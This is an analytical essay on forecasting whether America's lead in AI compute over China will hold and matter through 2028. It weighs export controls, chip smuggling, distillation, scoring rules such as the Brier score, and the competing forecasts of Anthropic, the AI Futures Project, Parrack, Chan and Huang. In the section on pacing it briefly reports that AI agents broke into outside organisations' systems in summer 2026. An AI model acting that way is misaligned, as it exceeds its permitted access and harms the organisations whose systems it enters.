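# Forecasting how AI and compute leads will shape great-power politics through 2028

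## What these forecasts claim and how they can be checked

Forecasts about AI and great-power politics predict which country will lead in artificial intelligence by a given date and how that lead will affect relations between states. Recent ones mostly concern the United States and China, and many extend no further than 2028. They usually start from compute, the processing capacity of the chips that train and run AI models.

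In September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said at a university in Dallas that the United States had half of the world's computing power in 2025 and would have 80 percent by 2028, and China 15 percent. He added that the United States was ahead of China in AI and had to stay ahead, "because if we get behind, nothing else matters". The Indian news agency IANS reported the remarks in *US to have 80 per cent of global computing power by 2028* (2026).

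The forecast contains three claims. The first, about shares of computing power, concerns inputs, which also include money and electricity. The second, about who is "ahead" in AI, concerns models. The third, that nothing else would matter, concerns political effects and is by far the largest. Customs records and construction timetables help check the claim about inputs, and test results help check the claim about models. The only evidence for the political effects is how governments behave, and the causes of that behaviour are much disputed.

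### From inputs to models to power

Each claim rests on the one before it. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, spells out both links in Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on the contest with China. Chips, it argues, are the most important ingredient in developing AI, and AI will soon be powerful enough to alter the balance of power among nations. (Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and wants tighter restrictions on them, so it has a stake in the argument.)

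Confidence should fall with each step in such a chain. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a forecaster sees an 80 percent chance that the United States reaches some large share of world compute. If it does, the forecaster sees a 60 percent chance that American models are well ahead, and if they are, a 50 percent chance that the lead changes how other powers behave. The chance of all three is then 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.24, or about one in four, even though each step has at least a 50 percent chance.

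That 24 percent covers only this one route. American influence could grow without a lead in models, and a country with weaker models could gain more from them by adopting them more widely in its firms, government and armed forces. JPMorganChase describes China's strategy as a bet on adoption and on building AI into physical systems. A full estimate of the political effect would have to include these other routes.

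A national lead in compute can also produce a smaller lead in research speed. Parrack's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026) starts from a national compute advantage of about nine to one. Between one leading American lab and a Chinese counterpart, the advantage is about 3.5 to one. Parrack estimates that this makes research perhaps 1.9 times as fast, because research does not speed up in proportion to the number of experiments run in parallel. Much less of the advantage is lost when the chips run finished models, since nine times the compute supports roughly nine times as many AI workers.

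Recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to partly or fully automate building the next generation of AI, could strengthen the link between compute and models. If AI systems do more of the research, a country with more chips in effect has more researchers, which is why Anthropic expects a compute advantage to compound.

### Compute, chips and models

Training a model means fitting its parameters, the many numbers that determine how it responds, to large amounts of data. Running the trained model to answer a question or carry out a task is called inference. Both training and inference need chips. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, puts the number of graphics processing units (the usual type of AI chip) used to train GPT-4 at roughly 25,000, and cites expert estimates that a single leading model could need millions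 by 2030.

A frontier model is one of the most capable in existence at a given date. The usual measure of the gap between US and Chinese AI is the model lag, which is the number of months between a US model reaching a level of capability and the first Chinese model matching it. Some frontier developers keep their models on their own servers. Others, including many Chinese developers, release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

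CSIS projected that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million, about three to one, but noted that the real gap was wider because the American chips were faster. To account for such differences, analysts convert different chips into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same processing capacity. Some use the newer B300 as the unit instead. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that the chips smuggled into China through 2025 amount to 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

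The compute ratio is American compute divided by Chinese compute. Bessent's figures of 80 and 15 percent imply a ratio of 5.3. Estimates of the national ratio from late 2026 are higher, ranging from about seven in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* to Parrack's nine. The ratio also depends on whether it compares countries or their leading developers. *Why America Wins*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates that the United States had 75 percent of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024 and China had 15 percent, a ratio of five, and expects those shares to hold through 2027. In its scenario, however, China pools most of its chips in one national project with 10 percent of world compute, while the leading American company has 15 to 20 percent. The ratio between the leading developers is therefore between 1.5 and two, which is why the scenario puts China only three to six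 months behind despite America's fivefold national lead in compute.

Counting by user gives yet another result. A Chinese company can rent chips in a data centre abroad and use them over the internet, which is known as remote access. Those chips are counted as the host country's by location but as China's by user. The CSIS figures exclude both Chinese use of foreign clouds and smuggled chips.

Export controls are the main policy affecting the ratio. Since 2022, the United States and its allies have restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. CSIS stresses that the controls are meant to slow Chinese AI, and that restricting semiconductors is the means. A developer short of these inputs can partly compensate through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Anthropic attributes the closeness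 of Chinese models to talent, loopholes in the controls, and large-scale distillation.

### Why the contest has two sides

Epoch AI places the United States and China "far ahead of everyone else" in AI development. Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations gives the counts behind that judgement in *The AI Balance of Power*: forty notable models from the United States in 2024, fifteen from China and three from Europe. The two countries also had about 90 percent of the total computing performance of the world's AI chip clusters in May 2025. American intelligence agencies' 2026 threat assessment similarly names China as "the most capable competitor", according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026).

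Third place is far behind. *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment study (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), found that all the major publicly reported AI data centres in Europe together appear to hold less computing power than one site Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana. Australia, Italy and South Korea had no major publicly known concentration of AI chips in operation.

The American position depends on allies. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes the best chips, and ASML, a Dutch one, makes the machines TSMC needs to produce them. Most of the compute counted as American also belongs to private firms. The Carnegie group estimates that Google alone holds about a quarter of the world's AI computing power, which is more than all of China holds by Segal's figures. Segal doubts that Washington has a settled relationship with such firms, and cites the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic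 over surveillance and autonomous weapons. A forecast that treats the United States as one actor with one stock of chips assumes that the government and these firms will cooperate.

### How to score a forecast

A forecast can be scored only if it has a clear date and one possible reading, and Bessent's is not yet that specific. About a week before the Dallas talk, IANS (2026) reported the same 80 percent from an event in North Carolina, but there Bessent put the American share in 2025 at about 60 percent instead of 50. In April, according to Miami Herald's *Bessent calls Anthropic's Mythos a breakthrough in China AI race*, he had attributed a figure of "70 or 80%" to studies that he did not name. Segal and the Carnegie group, who count clusters of AI chips, put the American share in 2025 at about 75 percent. Reaching 80 percent would be a historic shift from a base of 50 but a modest gain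 from 75. "By 2028" could also mean January or December, and the share could change a lot between the two because the buildout is so fast.

A checkable forecasting question might be "On 31 December 2028, will the United States host at least 80 percent of the world's AI compute, measured in H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI?" The forecaster answers with a probability. To forecast the share itself, the forecaster can give an interval instead, such as "between 68 and 82 percent, with 80 percent confidence". A wider interval is more likely to contain the true value but is less informative.

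Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. About 70 percent of the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70 percent chance happen, and about eight in ten of the forecaster's 80 percent intervals contain the true value. One result cannot show whether a forecaster is well calibrated, since an event with an 80 percent chance fails to happen one time in five.

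The commonest score for probabilities is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier published in 1950. It is the average squared distance between forecast and outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (f − o)²

Here f is the forecast probability, o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and N is the number of forecasts. Lower is better. A forecaster who gives the question above 80 percent scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the answer is yes and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it is no. Somebody who says 50 percent to everything always gets 0.25, as University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* explains. (Brier's original version runs from 0 to 2 and doubles all of these numbers, a common source of confusion when comparing published scores.)

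Because the score squares each error, an overconfident forecast can do worse than a forecast of 50 percent, even if it leans the right way. Suppose the true chance is 60 percent. A forecaster who says 80 percent can expect a score of 0.6 × 0.04 + 0.4 × 0.64 = 0.28, which is worse than the 0.25 from always saying 50 percent. Saying 60 percent gives an expected score of 0.24.

Bessent gave no probability, so once someone has defined the terms, readers can judge his forecast right or wrong, but they can't measure his calibration from it. His political claims are even harder to check. In May 2026, during a summit in Beijing, he said that China was interested in discussing guardrails for AI because of the American lead, Lawder (2026) reported for Reuters in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. Anyone can check whether talks take place, but no scoring rule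 can establish whether the lead caused them.

### Conditional forecasts and scenarios

A conditional forecast applies only if a stated condition comes true. Anthropic, for example, forecasts that if the United States and its allies act now against evasion of the export controls and against distillation, a secure lead of one to two years over Chinese models "may be possible". The forecast can't be scored if they don't act, and if they act only partly, people will argue over whether the condition was met. The wording "may be possible" also makes the forecast hard to prove wrong.

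The AI Futures Project does better here because it gives a forecast for both weak and strict enforcement of the chip restrictions. If enforcement stays as weak as it was when the group wrote, it expects a slight American lead in 2027 that shrinks to almost nothing by 2030. If enforcement is strict, it expects a strong American lead that lasts beyond 2035.

An unconditional forecast has to account for the chance that the policy is adopted. In another invented example, tighter controls have a 30 percent chance of being adopted, and the chance of a lead of a year or more is 60 percent with them and 10 percent without. The unconditional chance of such a lead is then 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.25. An advocate who quotes 60 percent and a sceptic who quotes 25 percent may both be honest and agree on all of these probabilities, since only the advocate's figure assumes that the controls are adopted.

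A scenario is a detailed story of how events might go. Anthropic offers two for 2028. In one, the United States defends its compute advantage and democracies set the rules for AI, while in the other, the United States leaves loopholes in its controls open and Chinese developers catch up or overtake. Anthropic gives neither a probability, and the outcome could easily fall between them, with loose controls and Chinese models still some way behind. Scenarios are useful for working out consequences, but each added detail makes a story easier to picture and less likely to happen exactly as told, so it is a mistake to grade one line by line. For example, the AI Futures Project has China pooling its chips from 2026. It deliberately chose an assumption that favours China to test whether an American lead would survive it. If China does not pool its chips, that does not count against the project's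 forecast of a lead.

### Why two years is an unusual horizon

Phillips-Robins and his co-authors estimate that an AI data centre in the United States takes about 24 months to go from project approval to running chips, compared with 22 in the United Arab Emirates and 42 in Germany. These figures exclude the early work on land and planning. A typical American project approved today, in December 2026, will therefore add little computing capacity before the end of 2028. Some projects go faster, and OpenAI switched on the first phase of its site in Abilene, Texas, in thirteen months. But most of the data centres that will matter by 2028 already exist or are under construction, and companies have already ordered much of the hardware to fill them. The largest American technology companies are spending some $670 billion on data centres and hardware in 2026 alone, about 2 percent of the country's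 GDP.

The forecasts would look quite different over a longer period, and analysts disagree about which side would benefit from more time. The AI Futures Project concedes that China will be in a strong position if the decisive advances come only in the 2030s, when it may be making good chips of its own. CSIS thinks the near term is easier for China, because a mix of smuggled, downgraded and domestic chips can still match the largest American training runs. CSIS expects that method to fail once a single model needs millions of chips.

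Export policy can change much faster than factories or power stations can be built. In April 2025 the Trump administration blocked exports to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. It allowed them in July and approved the more capable H200 in December, as the Hudson Institute recounts. China's share of compute in 2028 is probably harder to forecast than the American build-out, because so much of it depends on decisions that Washington can reverse in a week.

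## The case that America's compute lead will hold and prove decisive

People who expect the American lead to last mostly grant that China has able researchers, plenty of data and cheap electricity, but they argue that it is short of chips. Chhabra (2025), Anthropic's head of national security policy, testified to the Senate that China "meaningfully lags only on compute". This view is right only if the shortage lasts through 2028 and outweighs China's strengths.

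### Why the shortage should last

Washington has a large say in who can buy TSMC's chips because TSMC depends on American and allied equipment. In 2025, the AI Futures Project argued that Huawei could nearly match Nvidia's H100, but only with wafers (the silicon discs that carry the chips) from TSMC, and that tighter controls would leave it with whatever it could smuggle. The Chinese manufacturer SMIC makes its own wafers, but they have more defects and perform worse. To catch up fully, SMIC would need extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest chip patterns and which only ASML has ever built. The project therefore expected China to make significant numbers of its own chips in the early 2030s at best. Strict enforcement that also covered equipment and components could delay that until the late 2030s.

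The project also estimated that the controls made compute about 60 percent more expensive for Chinese companies, which were spending about a quarter as much on AI chips as American ones. On these figures, American companies were buying about 6.4 times as much compute (4 × 1.6), which fits the project's forecast that the existing fivefold lead would hold.

Others think the lead is growing. The American boom in data-centre spending "has no Chinese equivalent", according to Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. Anthropic cites an analysis of company roadmaps that puts Huawei's output at 4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Anthropic adds that China cannot mass-produce high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need.

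A common reply is that export controls push China to build its own chip industry sooner. Anthropic answers that Beijing launched its big chip programmes years before the controls, and that Chinese chipmakers are still stuck. This shows that state money has not been enough so far, but it can't show how much harder Beijing has pushed since 2022. The complaints of Chinese AI executives are better evidence. They name scarce compute as a chief constraint on their models, and one called the effect of supplying American chips to China "huge, really huge". (They would also like to buy the chips, of course.)

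All of this assumes that Taiwan's factories keep running. One reader of the AI Futures post asked why it left out a Chinese invasion of the island, after which "all bets would be off".

### From more chips to better models

Anthropic argues that more compute leads to better models in two ways. A developer with more chips can train larger models, which has produced most of the past gains in capability. It can also run more experiments to find better algorithms, which get more capability out of every chip it owns. Compute and algorithms reinforce each other more strongly once models do much of the research themselves, and "compute advantage compounds into algorithmic advantage". The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) expected a similar "self-reinforcing cycle" and concluded that the gap in capability "should widen" if technical trends hold and export controls increasingly hinder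 China.

The AI Futures Project agrees that "it all comes down to compute" but expects it to give America a much smaller lead, of only three to six months.

Part of the reason is that its scenario has China pool its chips while America's stay divided among companies. The project put Google's share of the world's advanced compute at about 15 percent, OpenAI's at 5 to 10 percent and DeepSeek's at barely 1 percent. Without pooling, individual Chinese developers have little compute. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

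Algorithms also spread between companies, which read each other's papers, probe each other's models and hire each other's staff. The project thinks this is why the big developers in both countries are within about a year of one another. This is in tension with Anthropic's argument about compounding, because if rivals soon learn each new method, the developer that paid for the experiments keeps its advantage in chips but little of its advantage in algorithms.

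The project doubts that China could make up for scarce chips with talent. It doubts that China has the edge in talent, since America recruits from the whole world, and argues that an edge would hardly matter anyway. In its model of automated research, a talent pool 1,000 times as large speeds up progress only 25-fold, because researchers run short of compute to test their ideas. The project says a Chinese advantage of two to four times "barely even registers" on that scale.

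That last step seems insufficiently justified. If returns diminish at a constant rate, a 25-fold gain from 1,000 times the talent implies a gain of about 1.9-fold from four times the talent. Parrack calculates the same 1.9-fold gain from a leading American lab's compute advantage over a Chinese one. By these estimates, a fourfold Chinese advantage in talent could cancel the American lab's compute advantage, so the argument depends heavily on the claim that China has no such talent advantage.

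### Anthropic's two versions of 2028

Anthropic divides the contest into four fronts: the intelligence of the best models, their adoption at home, their distribution abroad, and resilience, meaning a country's political stability through the economic upheaval. It ranks intelligence first because better models also win customers. It expects a continuing struggle for advantage, with no finish line.

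In the first scenario, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead in 2028 and the lead is growing. An American lab releases a much more capable model that year, and China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. American AI runs much of the world economy, and Chinese firms have few customers outside a small group of autocracies. The lead attracts allies, who enlarge the market for American AI and help set its rules. It also gives Washington leverage over Beijing on trade and AI governance, and Anthropic expects the lead to deter aggression.

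The military argument depends on who gets a capability first. Anthropic thinks a government could start using a new targeting or cyberattack capability within weeks of a model's release. Its example is its own Mythos Preview, which can find software flaws and chain them together unaided. Anthropic gave the model to selected partners in April 2026, and Firefox's developers used it to fix more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. If a Chinese lab had built such a model first, Beijing could have used it against American infrastructure before anyone had patched the flaws. The Firefox result is good evidence that a head start helps defenders, but the claims that it also brings deterrence and leverage are conjecture.

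In the second scenario, Chinese models are only a few months behind. Beijing puts them to use faster across the economy and the armed forces, and Huawei and Alibaba sell cheap, good-enough AI across much of the developing world. They can export their older chips because American ones, bought under licence, smuggled or rented abroad, meet demand at home. Chinese chip production is still weak and American models are still slightly better, yet the balance of power shifts towards China. So even on Anthropic's account, a lead in making chips is not enough unless the United States also keeps those chips, and the models trained on them, out of Chinese hands.

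Anthropic therefore wants Washington to stop chip smuggling, remote access to foreign data centres and leaks of chipmaking equipment; to punish distillation and make clear that it is illegal; and to promote exports of American AI. Anthropic and other technology companies have commercial interests at stake. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that the story of a race with China serves the companies that tell it.

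Freedom Frequency put the American lead at six to nine months in November 2026. For the lead to reach 12 months, the low end of Anthropic's range, by the end of 2028, Chinese developers would make 19 to 22 months' worth of American progress in the next 25 months, which would be only a modest slowdown. For it to reach 24 months, the high end, they would make just seven to ten months' worth, so Chinese progress would have to slow almost at once to well under half the American pace.

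### From chips to workers

Another version of the case holds even if China's models are as good as America's. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), first published by ChinaTalk as *Chinese AI Will Match America's*, accepted that China could build competitive models, since even American companies use only a fraction of their compute to train frontier ones. It compared the two countries to manufacturers with different numbers of factories. The smaller one can make an equally good product, but at a higher cost per unit, in smaller volumes and with less room to experiment. Similarly, a country short of chips can match the best model and still be unable to run it for everyone who wants it.

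Parrack, a researcher at Forethought, turns this into an argument about labour. After AI agents broke into outside organisations' systems in the summer of 2026, leaders of several AI companies called for "pacing", or deliberately running frontier research below full speed. Parrack argues that the United States can do this without losing its advantage, which is mainly its lead of several years in compute rather than its lead of a few months in research.

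Extra compute increases the number of AI workers more than it speeds up research. Parrack estimates that research speed grows roughly with the square root of compute, so four times the compute would about double the speed. The extra workers could staff firms or defend networks, and Parrack expects there to be enough of them to field several AI defenders for every Chinese AI attacker.

America's advantage in workers can exceed its ninefold advantage in chips. Suppose China has 1 unit of compute and the United States has 9. If China puts half of its compute into research, it has 0.5 units left for deployment. The United States can match that research effort and have 8.5 units left, or 17 times as much. This assumes a single American research effort. If three competing American labs each matched China's effort, the United States would have 7.5 units left, or 15 times as much.

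One of three objections Parrack considers is that China might pool its compute while American companies cannot. Even if China devoted half of its national compute to research, as the calculation above assumes, a large American lab could match that with a small part of its own chips. The margin is much smaller under the AI Futures numbers, in which China has a bigger share of world compute and pools two-thirds of it.

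Another risk is that the United States might slow down and then see its export controls fail. This is more serious, because the ninefold lead in compute depends on those controls. Suppose their failure doubled China's compute from 1 to 2, against America's 9, and China again put half into research. The United States could match that research compute and have 8 left against China's 1. Its lead in workers would fall by about half, from 17-fold to eightfold, but would still be large.

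The last is that the United States might fall behind by accident. Parrack's argument still holds if American and Chinese models are roughly equal, because the country with more chips can run more copies. It may not hold if Chinese models are clearly better, because nobody knows how many copies of a weaker model are worth one copy of a stronger one. In a task such as finding software flaws, no number of them may be enough.

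Pacing could slow China as well. In *How to pace the US frontier*, a later AI Futures Project post, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) point out that if American labs slow down, Chinese developers have weaker models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. How much this matters depends on how much of China's capability is its own. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) want analysts to ask this, and they separate what China gets from its own chips, talent and data from what it gets through smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and the use of American models. Parrack concedes that if China can steal the models themselves, the American lead is "functionally illusory", and that the labs are not on course to stop a determined state.

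### What the view predicts for the end of 2028

Put as statements that somebody could check on 31 December 2028, the view comes to roughly this:

- The compute ratio between the two countries is no lower than it is today. Anthropic expects it to be higher.
- China still cannot make leading AI chips in large numbers without foreign wafers, memory or machines.
- If Washington has tightened its controls and curbed distillation, no Chinese model matches the best American model of December 2027. If enforcement has stayed weak, the AI Futures Project's lag of three to six months implies that a Chinese model matched it between March and June 2028.
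- With the same measures in place, Chinese AI companies have little business outside a few autocracies.
- The United States runs at least nine times as much AI work as China. This follows from Parrack's argument and is the hardest to check, because it requires knowing what the chips are doing as well as where they are.

Anthropic also expects transformative AI, or what it calls a "country of geniuses in a data center", by 2028. *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, from the newsletter ChinAI, points out that in January 2025 Anthropic's chief executive expected such AI in 2026 or 2027, and questions the assumption that the contest will be decided in so short a time. A further delay would not affect the claims about chips, but it would weaken the claim that a lead in 2028 is decisive.

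Most of these predictions depend on enforcement of the export controls. The AI Futures Project thought a few hundred million dollars would be enough to secure the lead, and noted that the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces the controls, had a budget of only $200 million. The controls have large gaps. Anthropic cites a case in which prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. It also cites reports that Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models on restricted chips in Southeast Asia, which is possible because the law covers chip sales but not remote access.

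The House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 to close the remote-access gap, but by May the Senate had not passed the bill. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reported that in July Anthropic was again asking for tighter controls and warning that Chinese rivals were catching up through distillation. In mid-November, Hansen (2026) was still urging Congress to pass a law against distillation in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*. Bills that have not passed both chambers lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027. Even a law passed soon afterwards would not affect the chips already in China. The AI Futures Project attributes DeepSeek's early success to a large chip purchase made just before the controls took effect.

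## The case that China will stay close or catch up

On 16 November 2026, before Congress had closed the remote-access gap, the US Commerce Department announced a rule that requires licences for data centres in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil that host advanced chips for Chinese users. Existing sites have 90 days to get a licence, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post that draws on reporting by The Information.

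People who expect China to stay close doubt that such measures will add more than a few months to the American lead. They argue that following costs less than leading, that export controls push China to build its own chip industry, and that China has plenty of electricity and engineers and a state that can direct both. *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D* (2026), given to a House committee in April, makes the case carefully. Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, grants that the United States would have the decisive advantage if only compute and the race to artificial general intelligence mattered.

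### Why followers pay less

A leading developer pays for the experiments that fail as well as the ones that work, and rivals that learn its methods can skip the failures. Algorithms also keep improving, so the compute needed to reach any given level of capability keeps falling. A simple formula shows what this does to the model lag:

lag in years = log R / log (a × g)

The follower's lag in years is log R / log(a × g), where R is the leader's compute divided by the follower's, a is the factor by which better algorithms cut the compute needed each year, and g is the yearly growth factor of the follower's compute. Suppose a and g are both 3, which are invented numbers. With Parrack's ratio of 3.5 between a leading American lab and a Chinese one, the lag is log 3.5 / log 9 = 0.57 years, or about seven months. Each additional year of lag multiplies the required ratio by 9, so a one-year lag would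 take a ratio of 9 and a two-year lag a ratio of 81. This is a good reason to expect a lead of months.

The result depends on Chinese compute continuing to grow. If it stopped growing, g would be 1 and the same ratio of 3.5 would give a lag of about 14 months. The formula also assumes that the follower learns every new method immediately, so better secrecy would lengthen the lag.

Chinese developers have focused much of their research on using less compute, and Chan describes several of their techniques. One is the mixture-of-experts design, which divides a model into many blocks and uses only a few of them for each token (a word or piece of a word). This allows the model to be very large without needing much more compute to run.

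Chinese developers have also reduced the computation needed for attention, the step in which a model relates each token to the ones before it. Ordinary attention compares every pair, so the work grows with the square of the text's length. A text of 100,000 tokens needs about 5 billion comparisons. Comparing each token with only 2,000 others would take 200 million, or 25 times fewer, plus the work of choosing which ones to compare. DeepSeek Sparse Attention works this way, and Z.ai, another Chinese developer, has adopted it. Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, combines ordinary attention with linear attention, which keeps a running summary of fixed size so that the work grows only in proportion to length. Chan says Moonshot's design can handle texts of up to a million tokens.

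Quantization stores a model's parameters less precisely. Moonshot built Kimi K2 Thinking to run on 4-bit numbers, which take a quarter of the memory of 16-bit ones. Compression this heavy can make a model worse, and Chan cites research that found some loss of quality at very low precision.

These techniques help explain how Chinese developers get so much out of few chips. They do less to explain how China could overtake the United States, because Chinese labs publish much of this work, so American labs can use it too and keep the same proportional advantage in compute.

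Chan thinks distillation explains only part of China's progress, since it can improve a model only so far and Chinese papers contain real innovations. Parekh reports that in internal discussions in October, DeepSeek's researchers estimated that the American lead was three to six months and could grow to nine if distillation became impossible. By that rough estimate, distillation narrows the lead by three to six months.

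Anthropic and OpenAI have policed distillation much more aggressively since September. Chinese researchers say the newest American models put a statistical fingerprint in their text and give weaker answers to suspicious accounts. A nine-month lead would still leave China less than a year behind, but DeepSeek's estimate predates the November rule and so doesn't account for the loss of rented chips.

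### Whether the controls backfire

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, is the best-known advocate of the view that export controls help China. In an April 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that Chinese developers who can't buy Nvidia chips buy Huawei's instead, which gives Huawei money and scale, and then adapt their software to Huawei's hardware. China is the largest contributor of open models, and if those models come to run best on Huawei chips, customers in India, Africa and the Middle East will have a reason to buy Huawei chips too. Huang said it would be "a horrible outcome for our nation" if DeepSeek released a model on Huawei first.

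Huang cites 5G as a precedent. In CSIS's *NVIDIA’s Jensen Huang on Securing American Leadership on AI* (2025), he argued that American policy confined Huawei to a home market of a billion phone users, where it grew large enough to export to much of the developing world.

Nvidia has a lot of money at stake in China. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has valued China's AI market at $50 billion, and he told an audience in October 2025 that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 percent to zero, Fortune (2025) reported. Huang lost his job on 12 November 2026 in a scandal over a relationship with a woman reportedly linked to Chinese intelligence, and the board reinstated him 11 days later, according to Tatlow's *Jensen Huang is back for Nvidia—and for US national security* (2026). He repeated his argument for chip sales to China before Congress on 1 December, according to ABC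 News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). Two days later, Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him of boosting Nvidia's profits at the expense of national security, at a hearing transcribed in Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026).

Huang is also an unreliable guide to who is ahead. He told the Financial Times in November 2025 that "China is going to win the AI race." Later the same day he said that China was "nanoseconds behind", according to Axios' *Nvidia CEO says China on track "to win the AI race"* (2025). A month later, at CSIS, he called the first remark "a very good headline" and said American models were about six months ahead and American chips several generations ahead. He told Patel that the United States had 100 times as much compute as anywhere else, which is more than ten times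 the highest recent estimate.

The evidence that controls have sped up China's chip industry is better than Huang's figures. Beijing set out plans to lead in semiconductors in 2014, but Chan thinks American restrictions greatly accelerated the effort, first by cutting Huawei off from TSMC and then by limiting sales of AI chips and chipmaking tools. Nvidia had at least 90 percent of the Chinese AI chip market before 2023, but in 2025 Chinese chips had 41 percent. Some of that rise only reflects Nvidia's absence, since domestic makers gain share when their main rival leaves, even if they make no more chips. Still, Chinese labs that once had little reason to work with Huawei and Cambricon, another chipmaker, now help both companies improve their hardware and software.

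Any boost the controls give Chinese chipmaking may come too late to matter by 2028. Chan expects them to slow Chinese AI in the near term and perhaps speed up chipmaking there in the medium and long term. Huang said at CSIS that China's chip industry was doubling every year while the rest of the world's grew by 20 to 30 percent, and that at such rates it "doesn't take long to catch up". But Parekh puts the compute in Nvidia's 2026 chips at more than 25 times that in Huawei's. If Huawei doubled its output every year and Nvidia grew by 25 percent, the ratio between them would shrink by a factor of 1.6 a year, and Huawei would catch up in about seven years, around 2033.

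Huang also claimed that the United States loses leverage when it stops selling, because a country can't threaten to cut off a customer it no longer has. Patel objected that Tesla and Apple sold excellent products in China for years without locking anyone in. Huang replied that computing platforms are much harder to leave than car brands. When Patel pointed out that Anthropic runs its models on three kinds of chips, Huang conceded that this was possible but said it took a lot of work.

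Beijing does not want the dependence either, which is a bigger problem for the leverage argument. Beijing has been blocking imports of Nvidia chips and pressing companies to buy Chinese ones, and Huang joked at CSIS that both governments had banned Nvidia from China. Looser American rules would not restore much leverage if Beijing kept its own restrictions.

### What Chinese officials and companies say

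Chinese officials describe the controls as harmful. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the November rule "typical economic coercion" and said the United States was suppressing China's high-tech industries, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reported that the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted. State media have also suggested that the controls spur Chinese innovation. Global Times' *China urges US to correct erroneous practices* (2026), which covered an earlier protest from the ministry, linked to a commentary headed "Higher walls, stronger innovation". Both messages can be true if the controls hurt China now and help it later, as Chan believes.

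Tencent said in November that the new rule "sets everyone back in China". Its president, Martin Lau, told investors that everyone would have less advanced compute and that the rule would probably affect training timelines for Tencent's next models. Alibaba warned that it could affect some of the company's plans for data centres abroad. ABC News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026) reports both companies' statements and cites an estimate that rented foreign chips could supply about a third of China's AI compute by the end of 2027.

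Companies rarely exaggerate bad news to their own shareholders, so Lau's remarks are good evidence that the shortage is real. DeepSeek's behaviour is also consistent with a shortage. In November it reportedly capped daily use and cut off long conversations for non-paying users to save computing power (Lim, 2026, *The great game of squeezing AI compute access has intensified*).

### Electricity, engineers and the state

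Huang told Patel that plentiful energy "makes up for chips". Older chips use more electricity for the same work, but this matters less where power is cheap, so a Chinese company can link many weaker chips together. Huawei already sells such systems, which Chan says perform well but use more power than American equivalents. When Patel said that Huawei's 910C chip was a third to a half as capable as an Nvidia H200, Huang answered that China uses twice as many.

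China still needs a source for those extra chips, however, and Chan identifies advanced chip production as its main near-term bottleneck. Without ASML's best machines, Chinese factories print fine patterns in several passes on older ones, which ruins more chips and raises the cost of the rest. Huang also said that China has empty data centres with the power connected. If so, chips are scarcer than electricity, and more power stations won't help much before 2028.

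The claim about engineers is strong but often stated imprecisely. Huang has said both that half of the world's AI researchers are Chinese and that half are in China. The difference matters because many Chinese researchers work for American labs. In Freedom Frequency, the writer Dan Wang explains that higher pay and better access to compute draw them there. China can therefore also lose some of its talent if it is short of chips.

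The state gives China a more distinctive advantage. Its latest Five-Year Plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to overcome the controls, and Huawei coordinates a network of chip factories and equipment makers. A laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, though Chan thinks commercial use is probably years away.

Wang calls China an "engineering state" and the United States a "lawyerly society", and used to think China was better placed in the long run. He argued that China would have almost every other advantage if it solved its compute shortage. Over the past year he has moved away from that view, mainly because the gap in compute keeps widening. He thinks Chinese chips will need at least another decade to come close to competing with the best American ones. He also thinks the state holds back its own developers, because it presses them to use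 domestic chips and because technology founders have been wary of it since its 2020 crackdown on Jack Ma, the co-founder of Alibaba.

### How to explain the Chinese models of 2026

Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM models have kept China close to the frontier in 2026. Huang attributes such progress to a shortage of compute, which he says leads researchers to "come up with extremely smart algorithms". Parekh also thinks Chinese labs have a long record of becoming more efficient when resources are scarce. Chan, writing before Kimi K3 came out, listed smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation among the likely causes, along with efficiency.

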